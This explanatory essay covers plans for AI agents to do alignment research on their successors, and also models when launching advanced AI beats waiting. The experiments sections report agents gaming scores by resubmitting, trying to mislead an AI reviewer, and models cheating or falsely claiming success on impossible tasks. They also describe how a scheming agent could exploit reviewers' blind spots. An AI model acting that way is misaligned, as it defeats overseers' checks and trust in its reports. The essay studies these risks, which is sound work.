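Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), at the UK government's AI Security Institute, describe and criticise the plan in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. In their account, developers first build an AI agent that can do alignment research, such as writing code, running experiments and designing tests for other models. They confirm that it isn't scheming, which means covertly pursuing an aim of its own. The agent and human researchers then study the next, slightly more capable agent and estimate the probability that it isn't scheming either.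 If the estimate is good enough, the developers put the new agent to work on its own successor, with people doing less of the research each time.

| Step | What has to be true | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Build the first research agent | It is good enough to help, and it isn't scheming | It could sabotage all the later work |
| Have it study the next agent | It finds a method that works on a more capable system | The plan stalls, but the developers know and can stop |
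| Check its work | People can tell sound research from research that only looks sound | The developers trust the next agent for bad reasons |
| Put the next agent to work | It behaves in use as it did in tests | An untrustworthy agent now produces the evidence about its successor |
| Repeat | Each gap in ability stays small, and checking keeps up | Later research builds on earlier mistakes |

Bowkis and colleagues worry most about the checking step, because a failure there leaves the developers falsely confident. Suppose an agent invents a test of honesty that has a hidden flaw, and later agents use it to choose the training methods that score best. Every result that depends on the test then has the same flaw, and nobody has a reason to look for it.

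The plan also needs each handover to be very reliable. Nobody knows how likely each one is to succeed, but if the chance were 95%, provided that all the earlier ones had succeeded, the chance of ten successes in a row would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. At 99%, it would be about 90%.

### OpenAI's four-year plan

OpenAI adopted a plan of this kind in July 2023. Ilya Sutskever, one of its founders, and Jan Leike, who led its alignment research, set up a team to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI within four years. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured. The team first aimed to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human, which the company could then run in large numbers.

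People will one day have to supervise AI that is more capable than they are. In December 2023 the team published an experiment on a small version of this problem, in which a weak model supervised a strong one. The team trained GPT-4 on the often mistaken answers of a model about as capable as GPT-2. GPT-4 usually performed better than the weaker model, but worse than if it had been trained on correct answers.

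Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. He moved to Anthropic and continued working on automated alignment research. The plan's four years would have ended in July 2027, so the team didn't last long enough to show whether the plan could work. The team's end is better evidence about whether a company in a race will keep funding safety research, which the plan also requires.

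### Experiments with automated alignment researchers

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, gave nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of weak supervision. The agents had to train a model to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred, using a model an eighth of its size as the teacher. They proposed their own ideas, ran the experiments and shared what they found.

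The researchers measured how much of the gap between a weak teacher and a well-taught student each method recovered:

gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score after learning from correct answers − teacher's score).

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student that learned from correct answers is right 80% of the time, a student that learns from the teacher and scores 70% has recovered half the gap. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods, and the best method recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

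Their methods did not always work elsewhere. The best one also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another worked on the mathematics but not the coding. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's full-scale training system, the gain was half a point, which could easily be chance. They suspect they applied the method badly.

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. Some changed their answer to a single question and resubmitted, because a higher score meant the new answer was correct. In mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers blocked the old ones.

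Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that people's only meaningful role in this research had been to propose the directions. Four months later, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether agents needed people to do even that (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, 2026). They chose ten known failures, including deception, agreeing with a user's mistakes, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a way to train it out of a small model.

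A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. Each failure had three to five tests, and a method scored zero unless it improved on all of them. The best methods closed from 26% of the gap, when the failure was agreeing with users' mistakes, to 96%, when it was exploiting loopholes in a goal. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

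For comparison, 28 safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their proposals covered seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while each winning AI method was the best of about 150. But starting agents with a human idea made no difference to the results, so the role Clark described had shrunk.

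People still chose the failures and the tests, and those choices mattered a lot. When the agents worked on only one test per failure, their methods did not carry over to other tests. Chen and colleagues first published the work as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026). The later title describes the result better because it drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized".

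In another part of the study, a slightly weaker model helped align a stronger one, as the plan requires. Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scored two points higher on an index of general ability. It tried more than 50 sets of training examples in about 60 hours. The best set closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released after full alignment training.

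This is encouraging, but there are large reservations. The unfinished model had already received some alignment training. Sonnet 5 was also optimising its score on the same simulated conversations that produced the 65%, so the figure probably overstates how well it did. And the study covered only ten failures that the researchers had chosen, whereas a more capable model might fail in ways nobody has thought to test.

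Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent described in its written reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In eight attempts, the agent tried to mislead the AI system that reviewed proposals. The researchers caught these attempts and used none of them, but they warn that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

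### Whether checking is easier than inventing

Optimists argue that people can check research they could not have done themselves, much as a student can follow a proof without being able to discover it. In support of this, Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them.

The argument is strong where there is a clear score, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that the most important questions in alignment don't have one. Developers want to know how a model would behave if it had the chance to do serious harm, but they can't safely test this by giving it that chance. They have to study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much they can infer from the results.

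Experts can be wrong for a long time. In the nineteenth century, most physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. An experiment in 1887 found no sign of it, and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity did not need it. The physicists' mistake did no great harm. But if developers wrongly conclude that a very capable model is safe, they may release it before anyone finds the mistake.

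In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well experts and AI judge safety research. They had AI write research proposals and asked experienced safety researchers to rate them. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed about which of two was better only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Baig and colleagues then let them talk, and kept only the 92 pairs on which someone had a strong and clear preference. They estimate that researchers agree on 77% of those pairs. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60%, with a margin of error of about ten points.

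These figures measure agreement, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better. Proposals are also harder to judge than finished experiments. Even so, experts' frequent disagreement about where to start should worry anyone who expects people to steer a much larger volume of AI-written safety research.

Bowkis and colleagues think that AI's mistakes will be harder to catch than people's. Developers train AI partly on human approval, so the errors that remain tend to be those that reviewers miss. AI also makes mistakes that people wouldn't expect. An agent testing whether another model is scheming might name its file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to that model. Reviewers will also have more papers to read, and some arguments may eventually be too difficult for anyone to follow.

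Copies of one model also tend to share blind spots, which makes their combined evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose developers initially think a new model is as likely to be scheming as honest. Ten papers then each report a result that is twice as likely from an honest model as from a scheming one. If the papers are independent, the odds of honesty become 2¹⁰ to 1, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. If all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption, together they may provide little more evidence than one paper. The odds of honesty are then only about 2 to 1, and the chance of scheming is still about 33%.

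Researchers have two main ideas for making the checking easier. One is to train AI on questions that people can mark, and hope the skill carries over to questions they can't. But confirming that it has carried over requires someone who can judge the harder answers. The other is to break a hard question into parts that people can judge, for instance by having two AI systems debate it. Bowkis and colleagues object that some parts will still be matters of judgment, and that existing methods don't combine uncertain, overlapping answers well. They suggest testing such methods on questions that specialists can already answer, to see whether the methods help non-specialists reach the right conclusion. Optimists and critics could both accept the result of such a test.

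All these problems arise even if the AI is doing its best. A scheming agent would have a reason to look for errors that its reviewers would miss, and could protect its aims by passing those aims on to the next model. The agents in the experiments mostly cheated to get better scores, which falls far short of scheming. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests of other models, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success on 29%. The testers could tell because they knew the tasks were impossible, but a developer reviewing a new theory of alignment wouldn't have that advantage.

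### The same skills speed up capabilities

Optimists also argue that as AI becomes more capable, it will do more and better safety research. This is probably true, but a company can use the same AI to build more capable systems.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well AI models decide which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, a skill that is useful for both. They gave the models eight open-ended research problems, most of them about training AI. A separate AI agent wrote the code, and each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one specialised chip. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt as the standard.

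A model's score is the amount of computing an expert needed to reach a result, divided by the amount the model needed to reach the same result. If the expert needed 20 hours and the model 10, the model scored 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It cost about $280 per attempt, compared with about $9,100 for an expert. Since December 2025, the best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months, but the quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months.

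The models mostly combined known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the models' submissions, and it found no new inventions. It found none in the experts' work either, so the result isn't evidence that people would have been more original. But aligning AI that is far more capable than people may require new ideas, and nothing in the study suggests that AI is about to produce them.

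In a smaller experiment that is more relevant to safety, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of the problems, so the model had to work out for itself what counted as progress. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, chance could explain the drop. If the drop is real, it suggests that AI will help least with research that has no clear score, which is more common in safety than in capabilities.

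The difference matters because speeding up both kinds of research equally would not change which finishes first. Suppose that without AI's help, dangerous systems would arrive in five years and adequate safeguards in four. If AI makes both kinds of research five times as fast, the safeguards still arrive first, after about ten months instead of four years. But suppose that 40% of the safety work is human review that AI can't speed up. By the bottleneck formula, the safeguards then take

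4 × (0.4 + 0.6/5) = 2.1 years,

while the dangerous systems arrive after one. The help from AI has turned a one-year lead for safety into a lag of about a year.

Capabilities research has bottlenecks too, such as the supply of chips, so the lag could be smaller or disappear. But Chen and colleagues expect the problem to get worse. Their agents could try many methods because each took only half an hour to train. More serious failures may appear only after a model has been working for days, so each experiment will take longer. They worry that alignment will keep improving, but more slowly than ability.

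Companies could also assign most of their research agents to safety, or develop AI skills that help safety more than other research. One of the people behind *TASTE* argues on LessWrong that judging safety proposals is such a skill, because most other tests of research judgment use problems with clear scores. The argument is reasonable, but it is unclear whether good judgment about safety would help only safety research.

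### A model with two clocks

To be in time, safety research has to produce safeguards that are good enough for an AI system that could cause a disaster people couldn't stop, and sound reasons to trust those safeguards, before anybody has such a system.

We can estimate the chance that the safeguards come first by dividing the future into periods. For each period, we multiply the probability that the dangerous ability arrives then by the probability that the safeguards would already be ready, and then we add up the results. The table does this for two imaginary readers, one who expects dangerous AI soon and thinks alignment is hard, and another who expects it later and is more hopeful about alignment.

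| When the dangerous ability arrives | First reader | Second reader |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2029 | 50% × 10% = 5% | 15% × 30% = 4.5% |
| 2030–2035 | 25% × 35% = 8.8% | 25% × 60% = 15% |
| 2036–2045 | 15% × 60% = 9% | 35% × 85% = 29.8% |
| After 2045 | 10% × 80% = 8% | 25% × 95% = 23.8% |
| **Safeguards come first** | **31%** | **73%** |

Either reader can use the table to see what would help. If better safety research raised the first reader's 10% to 30%, the total would rise 10 points, to 41%. If a slowdown moved half the first reader's 50% into the following period, the total would rise about 6 points, to 37%. The slowdown helps only because the reader expects safety research to continue during it.

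People who expect AI to do the safety research can use a higher right-hand number in each multiplication. But the same AI may also make the dangerous ability arrive sooner. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the median date for superintelligent AI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast.

The hardest part is knowing when the safeguards are ready. Developers can measure whether a model can break into a network, but they have to judge whether their safeguards are adequate, and the evidence for that may come from research done by AI. Flawed research could convince them that the safeguards are ready when they aren't.

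The model gives the chance that safeguards won't be ready in time. Even then, catastrophe might not follow, because developers might keep a dangerous system contained, or it might never do anything terrible. To estimate the chance of catastrophe, a reader has to multiply the model's result by the chance that late safeguards lead to one.

### What researchers, forecasters and the public expect

In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about Russell's warning that advanced AI may do exactly what people ask for and not what they want. Of those asked, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on now. The survey also found that 70% wanted society to give safety research in general a higher priority.

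One likely safeguard is being able to learn the true reasons for an AI system's choices. Among respondents, 61% thought it unlikely that users of typical leading systems in 2028 would be able to do this, and 20% thought it likely. The median respondent gave about even odds that users of at least some leading systems would be able to in 2043. If these forecasts are right, developers may have to trust systems whose reasoning they can't fully inspect.

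Half of the researchers gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction. This is compatible with the first reader's pessimism about safeguards. If there is a 69% chance that safeguards come too late and a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, then at most about 1 in 14 of the cases where safeguards come too late end in such an outcome. Someone who holds both views is counting on luck or other defences to prevent it in the rest.

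Forecasters disagree even more about AI's danger than about its speed. In August 2025, METR published a small study with the Forecasting Research Institute in which eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. The median was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. The two groups' estimates were much closer, at 20.5% and 18%, when they were told to assume that AI could beat human researchers on month-long projects.

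The experts and superforecasters came no closer to agreeing on what would follow. They forecast the chances of four extreme events, including disasters on the scale of Covid and huge changes in the world's energy use. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold speed-up didn't close the gap. The groups are too small to represent anyone else, but the result suggests that faster AI progress alone won't settle the argument about risk. People also need to agree on how AI would cause a disaster and what would stop it.

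Many people doubt that companies and the government will manage the risks of AI. In surveys by the Pew Research Center in 2024, 59% of US adults and 55% of AI experts had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% of the adults and 53% of the experts doubted that the government would regulate it effectively. These surveys measure trust and don't measure whether a technical solution is possible.

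The doubters include employees of leading AI companies, who published *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. The statement now has 1,386 signatures. They see "a real risk" that AI will advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. Because no company or country wants to slow down alone, they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. They don't ask for the slowdown to begin immediately.

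### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it better from theft, and Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

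The AI Futures Project's median estimate was that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days. The postponement can be much shorter than the delay because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue in the meantime and its rivals have not stopped. Another company may also reach the dangerous capabilities first, in which case Anthropic's delay would hardly affect the date.

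In the two-clock model, three days would barely change the first clock. The delay could help the second more if the company uses the six weeks to find and fix faults it would otherwise have missed. Amodei also announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new leading model for capabilities research. Safety researchers could use the model during those days, which would give them a short head start.

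Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes the change of direction but thinks it is far too small. He writes for the AI Futures Project, whose members do not believe anyone is a year or two away from knowing how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence, even if AI speeds up the research. They think making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so they want an international agreement. Amodei thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, and believes it is possible to build AI safely.

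The experiments so far can't settle this disagreement, because they all used failures or scores that people had already defined. In a more useful test, people would hide an unfamiliar fault in a model and see whether AI systems could find and fix it without being told what to look for. If the systems succeeded on several such faults, in models stronger than themselves, that would be a good reason to expect AI to be able to do safety research sooner.

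## How to weigh the cost of waiting against the risk

If AI would save lives, some people will die in each year of delay whom it would have saved. But launching it a year too early could kill many more if it causes a catastrophe. The simplest way to compare the two is to assume that people care only about those alive today, that a successful launch brings a large gain in healthy life, and that a failed one kills everyone.

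### A break-even rule

The value of launching at time *t* is then

value = *S*(*t*) × (1 − *P*(*t*)) × *G*

where *S* is a person's chance of still being alive at that time, *P* is the chance that the launch causes a catastrophe, and *G* is what a survivor gains from success.

Waiting lowers *S*, because people die in the meantime, but it raises 1 − *P* if the technology becomes safer. Over a year, *S* shrinks by a fraction equal to the yearly chance of dying, and 1 − *P* grows by a fraction equal to the fall in *P* divided by 1 − *P*. Waiting therefore pays while

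yearly fall in *P* / (1 − *P*) > yearly chance of dying.

The best date doesn't depend on *G*. A bigger gain gives people more reason to launch soon, but it also gives them more to lose if the launch goes wrong, and these two effects cancel out.

About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, so the yearly chance of dying is about 0.75%. If the risk of catastrophe is 10% and a year of safety work would lower it to 9%, the reduction divided by the current 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe is 1/90, or 1.1%. That is more than 0.75%, so waiting is worthwhile. If the work would lower the risk only to 9.5%, the result is 0.56%, which is too small to justify waiting.

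The result is the same when counted in people. Launching today gives 8 billion people a 90% chance of benefiting, so 7.2 billion would be expected to benefit. Waiting a year would give 7.94 billion people a 91% chance, which would raise the expected number by about 25 million. If the chance rose only to 90.5%, the expected number would fall by about 14 million.

The comparison has to be repeated each year. In the table, the risk starts at 10% and falls by a tenth of its current level every year.

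| Years waited so far | Risk now | Fall in the next year | Fall / (1 − *P*) | Wait another year? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 1.00 points | 1.11% | Yes |
| 1 | 9.0% | 0.90 points | 0.99% | Yes |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.81 points | 0.88% | Yes |
| 3 | 7.3% | 0.73 points | 0.79% | Yes |
| 4 | 6.6% | 0.66 points | 0.70% | No |

The best plan here is to wait four years and then accept a risk of 6.6%. The rule leaves out a good deal:

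- It assumes that researchers can turn extra time into safety.
- It looks only one year ahead, so it could recommend launching just before a breakthrough in safety.
- It ignores the value of the years people live while they wait, which is small only if the gain from success is very large.
- It ignores other dangers during the wait, such as war or misuse of weaker AI.
- It gives no weight to anyone not yet born.

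Nobody can measure the risk of catastrophe to within one percentage point, and in METR's small study the forecasts of experts and superforecasters were much further apart than that. The rule can't produce a date, but it shows that the timing depends less on the level of risk than on how fast it is falling.

### Bostrom's surgery

Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) gives the most detailed calculation of this kind. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette because people will die anyway if they never launch superintelligent AI.

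He first compares launching now with never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If AI kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching then raises life expectancy if

(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below 97%. If AI added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%. These limits are easy to misuse. They show when launching beats *never* launching, and a person who accepted them could still prefer to launch in ten years.

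Bostrom then lets the launch date vary. The table gives some of the waiting times he finds best. The percentages in the first column are shares of the current risk, so at 10% a year, a 20% risk falls to 18% in the first year.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk starts at 5% | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% | Risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
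| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The best wait is short when safety improves very slowly, because waiting achieves little, and also when it improves very fast, because the safety work is soon done.

Many of these waits are too short because Bostrom sets the yearly chance of dying at 2.5%, which is 1 divided by 40 years. That rate gives the right average lifespan but puts too many of the deaths in the early years. It implies 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the yearly total implied by the 170,000 deaths a day he quotes. With a rate of 0.75%, his formula would give a wait of more than ten years, instead of eight months, for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth a year. The death rate of people alive today will rise as they age, but even 1% gives a wait of over eight years.

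His more elaborate versions allow for people who care less about the distant future, and for people who would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. Both changes tend to lengthen the wait. He also expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built the dangerous system, because they can then study it directly. He therefore advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that they should develop the AI quickly, then pause for months or a few years before putting it into full use. This works only if they can contain the finished system while they study it and their rivals give them the time.

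Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, and he lists many ways a pause could backfire. For example, work could move to less careful countries or to the military, or a short pause could become permanent. Olle Häggström, a mathematician, still reads the paper as mostly in favour of rushing. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls arguing for faster AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58, so he has more to gain personally from early cures than most people alive.

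### Whose lives count

The answer is very different for someone who gives future generations equal weight. In his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom considered how many people could live if humanity settled other galaxies. Each year of delay in settling them loses an enormous number of possible lives, but extinction loses all of them. He calculated that, because galaxies last for billions of years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

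The break-even rule can represent this view with one change. If only humanity's survival matters, the loss from waiting a year is the chance that something else wipes out humanity in that year. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares risks in this way. If the yearly chance of extinction from other causes is 0.05%, and AI risk starts at 10% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait grows from four years to about 29, and the AI risk at launch is about 0.5%.

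*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay in favour of faster AI, argues that extinction by AI would not mean losing everything, because AI systems that replaced humanity could still spread through the universe. On this view, the loss would be limited to the eight billion people alive today. This argument works only if a future of AI systems would be about as valuable as a human one, which is hard to assume of systems that had killed everyone.

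For people alive today, the answer depends on age and health. The table applies the rule to four people, again with a starting risk of 10%.

| Person | Yearly chance of dying | Fall in risk that justifies a year's wait |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy 20-year-old | 0.07% | 0.06 points |
| Average person | 0.75% | 0.7 points |
| 80-year-old in a rich country | About 5% | 4.5 points |
| Patient with an even chance of dying this year | 50% | No fall is large enough |

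Bostrom adds that a society which gives extra weight to its worst-off members should launch earlier, since the old, sick and poor have less to lose and less time to wait. Under a contrary view, a person who has reached about 70 has had a full life and gains little from further years. The young then have the most to lose from an early launch, and the wait should be much longer. Bostrom rejects this view because old people value their lives highly. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a year of life in exchange for excellent health. But those patients were choosing for themselves, so their answers don't show that they would risk their grandchildren's lives to live longer.

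A reader commenting on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected more broadly that any earlier generation that reasoned this way would have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Replying to a different comment, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct, but that it could be part of a more plausible view.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

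Charles Jones, one of the economists whose growth model appears earlier, asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) how much risk of extinction is worth taking for greater wealth. In his first model, AI makes people 10% richer for every year they use it, and each year of use carries a 1% chance of extinction, a figure he chose for illustration. Americans value a year of life at roughly $250,000, about six times what an average person spends in a year. The cost of another year of AI is therefore 1% × 6 = 6% of yearly spending, and the gain is 10%, so they should use it. If the risk were 2%, the cost would be 12%, and they should not use it at all.

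As people get richer, another dollar means less to them and another year of life is worth more. They should stop running the AI when a year of life is worth ten times their yearly spending. How soon that happens depends on how fast extra money loses its value, which economists measure with γ. If γ is 1, people should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk of extinction.

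In Jones's second model, the risk comes only once, at the start, and AI may also halve the death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table shows the largest risk worth taking if AI raises economic growth from 2% a year to 10%.

| Value of γ | AI brings only wealth | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

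At γ = 2, even infinite wealth would justify a risk of only 7%, because money can do a person only so much good. The model puts no such limit on longer life. The case for taking a large risk therefore depends mostly on medicine, and the middle column is the relevant one for a person who doubts the promised cures. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that the decision may fall to a few people who are unusually willing to take risks and might act as if γ were 1 or less.

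Jones also finds that giving more weight to the future can make people accept more risk. With γ at 2 and infinite wealth, the limit rises from 30% to 91% if AI halves the death rate, because every future generation would live longer too. This is consistent with "Astronomical Waste" because Jones compares using AI now with never using it. If people could wait and get the same longer lives later at lower risk, concern for future generations would favour waiting.

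Jones acknowledges that his model leaves out delay and spending on safety. A post by Houlden (2024) extends the model to include safety progress during a pause. A correction in August 2025 reported that a coding error had hidden some cases in which pausing was the best choice, so even whether such a model favors pausing can depend on details that few readers check.

Spending on safety could reduce the risk faster without a longer wait. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, uses the Covid pandemic as a guide. The United States gave up about 4% of a year's output to reduce a risk of death of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large, which suggests spending on a similar scale could be worthwhile if it works.

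### Which delays postpone a cure

A delay can do harm even when trials are slow. If a drug needs ten years of testing and AI designs it in 2031 instead of 2030, patients get it in 2041 instead of 2040. The delay makes no difference to people who die before 2040, but the drug arrives too late for those it would have saved over the following year.

A delay in AI may postpone cures by less than the length of the delay. Suppose hospitals can start trials of 100 new drugs a year, and 300 promising drugs are already waiting. If a pause stopped companies from designing new drugs for a year, the trials would continue and the queue would shrink to 200. Patients would lose only if the delayed drugs were much better than the ones in the queue.

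How much is lost by waiting also depends on the kind of pause. If a company stops training larger models, biologists can keep using the current ones. If it finishes a powerful model but doesn't release it, a few supervised researchers could still use it to look for treatments, though at some risk. Meanwhile, health services could build laboratories, recruit patients for trials faster and get existing medicines to people who lack them.

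To account for this, the break-even rule should multiply the yearly chance of dying by the share of the delay that reaches patients. If a one-year pause postpones cures by three months, the chance of dying during the delay is about 0.19% instead of 0.75%. Lowering a 10% risk by half a percentage point, which is worth 0.56%, then easily justifies the pause.

Forecasters expect Anthropic's six-week training delay to postpone dangerous abilities by about three days. If it also postpones cures by three days, it has to lower a 10% risk by only about 0.006 percentage points to be worth it.

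Medical progress can also make waiting less deadly. In Bostrom's example, people become confident that within five years a treatment will slow age-related decline by 90%. They could then wait 50 years for AI to become safer, with about the same chance of dying as they face over less than ten years today. The least deadly way to wait would therefore be to improve medicine with AI that carries little risk of its own. Bostrom doubts, however, that AI just short of general intelligence would reduce deaths as quickly as in his example, because treatments have to pass trials and then reach the whole world.

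### Whether medicine needs general AI

In *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (2026), Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, argues against relying on superintelligence. She accepts that AI can help with cancer, which kills more than 600,000 Americans a year. But according to the institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer*, she sees the complexity of biology, poor data and bad incentives as bigger obstacles than a lack of intelligence. She would use AI to help develop drugs, run trials and cut medical bureaucracy.

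In the Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, Javorsky, who lost a parent to cancer, argues that companies use a false promise of cures to justify a dangerous race. Her institute campaigns for limits on the most powerful AI, so she is not neutral in this dispute either. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, lost his mother and several friends to the disease. In *F Cancer*, he disagrees with parts of the essay but shares its objection to treating technology as a solution to everything.

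Others have doubts about today's general models in particular. *Tech giants see a cure for cancer in AI* (Angelo, 2026) reports that in March 2026 David Ricks, head of the drug company Eli Lilly, found AI "not particularly good" at problems in biology and chemistry. The models have improved since then. The journalist Kelsey Piper, who expects AI to change much else, told Demsas that language models do best when someone can check the answer, and that much of cancer research can't be checked quickly.

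The main reply to Javorsky is that narrow tools do not address the hardest diseases. Transformer explains that a tool like AlphaFold works on single molecules, which suits diseases with a single molecular cause, such as sickle cell anaemia and cystic fibrosis. But most older people die of heart disease, cancer or diseases of the brain, which involve many kinds of cells and several organs. A general AI could study these cells and organs together, choose the experiments and connect results that specialists in different fields never compare.

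That is an advantage, but a general AI would need the same missing measurements. The diseases for which such an AI is most needed, such as Alzheimer's, also tend to have the slowest trials, so its largest extra benefits would arrive last.

Medicine can make better use of the general models it already has, as a third option besides narrow tools and a future superintelligence.

| Kind of AI | What it can do for medicine | Main dangers | Would a pause on more powerful models stop it? |
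|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tools | Predict protein shapes, suggest molecules, read scans | Errors, and misuse of tools that design biological molecules | No |
| Today's general models | Analyse data, write code, help plan studies and trials | Errors and misuse, and some loss of control in tests | No |
| Future general AI | Run whole research programmes | All of these, on a larger scale | Yes |

Demsas recounts how the owner of a dog with cancer used ChatGPT to find the people, machines and techniques for a personalised vaccine. ChatGPT helped an amateur organise work that specialists and narrower tools then carried out, but it didn't make the vaccine or cure the dog. If hospitals and laboratories have yet to use this kind of help, medicine could gain some of AI's benefits without anyone building more dangerous systems.

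### A patient who would wait

Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes this point in *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* (The Atlantic, June 2026). She learned at 20 that she carries a mutation that greatly raises her risk of cancer. Amodei, then a cancer researcher, became her mentor. Her mother, who has the same mutation, developed breast cancer at 45. Shortly before writing the essay, Pierson, now 35, had her ovaries removed, which brought on menopause and left her unable to conceive naturally.

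She still hopes for slower progress, partly because she wouldn't bet her life on AI curing cancer soon. Like many biologists, she thinks a shortage of data will hold research back, and she adds that doctors can't experiment freely on patients. She also thinks researchers have hardly begun to use the AI they already have. Her doctoral students now describe an analysis in plain English and let AI write the code.

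Her other reason is that powerful AI will affect much more than medicine. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it at first blocked most basic questions about biology because it feared that people might use the model to make biological weapons. This made the model less useful for cancer research than weaker ones. Days later the US government barred foreigners from using it, and Anthropic shut it down entirely. This suggests that moving fast doesn't always get better tools to medical researchers sooner, because a model too dangerous to release freely may be of little use to them. Transformer quotes Pierson's conclusion, "I will wait a little longer for a cure".

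*The costs of caution* argues that if human scientists could cure cancer by 2200, AI that can do their work has a good chance of curing it far sooner, and that every year of caution leaves people to die of diseases that AI could have cured. A reader replied that society already holds back some dangerous research, such as experiments that make viruses more infectious, and that cancer research doesn't need general AI.

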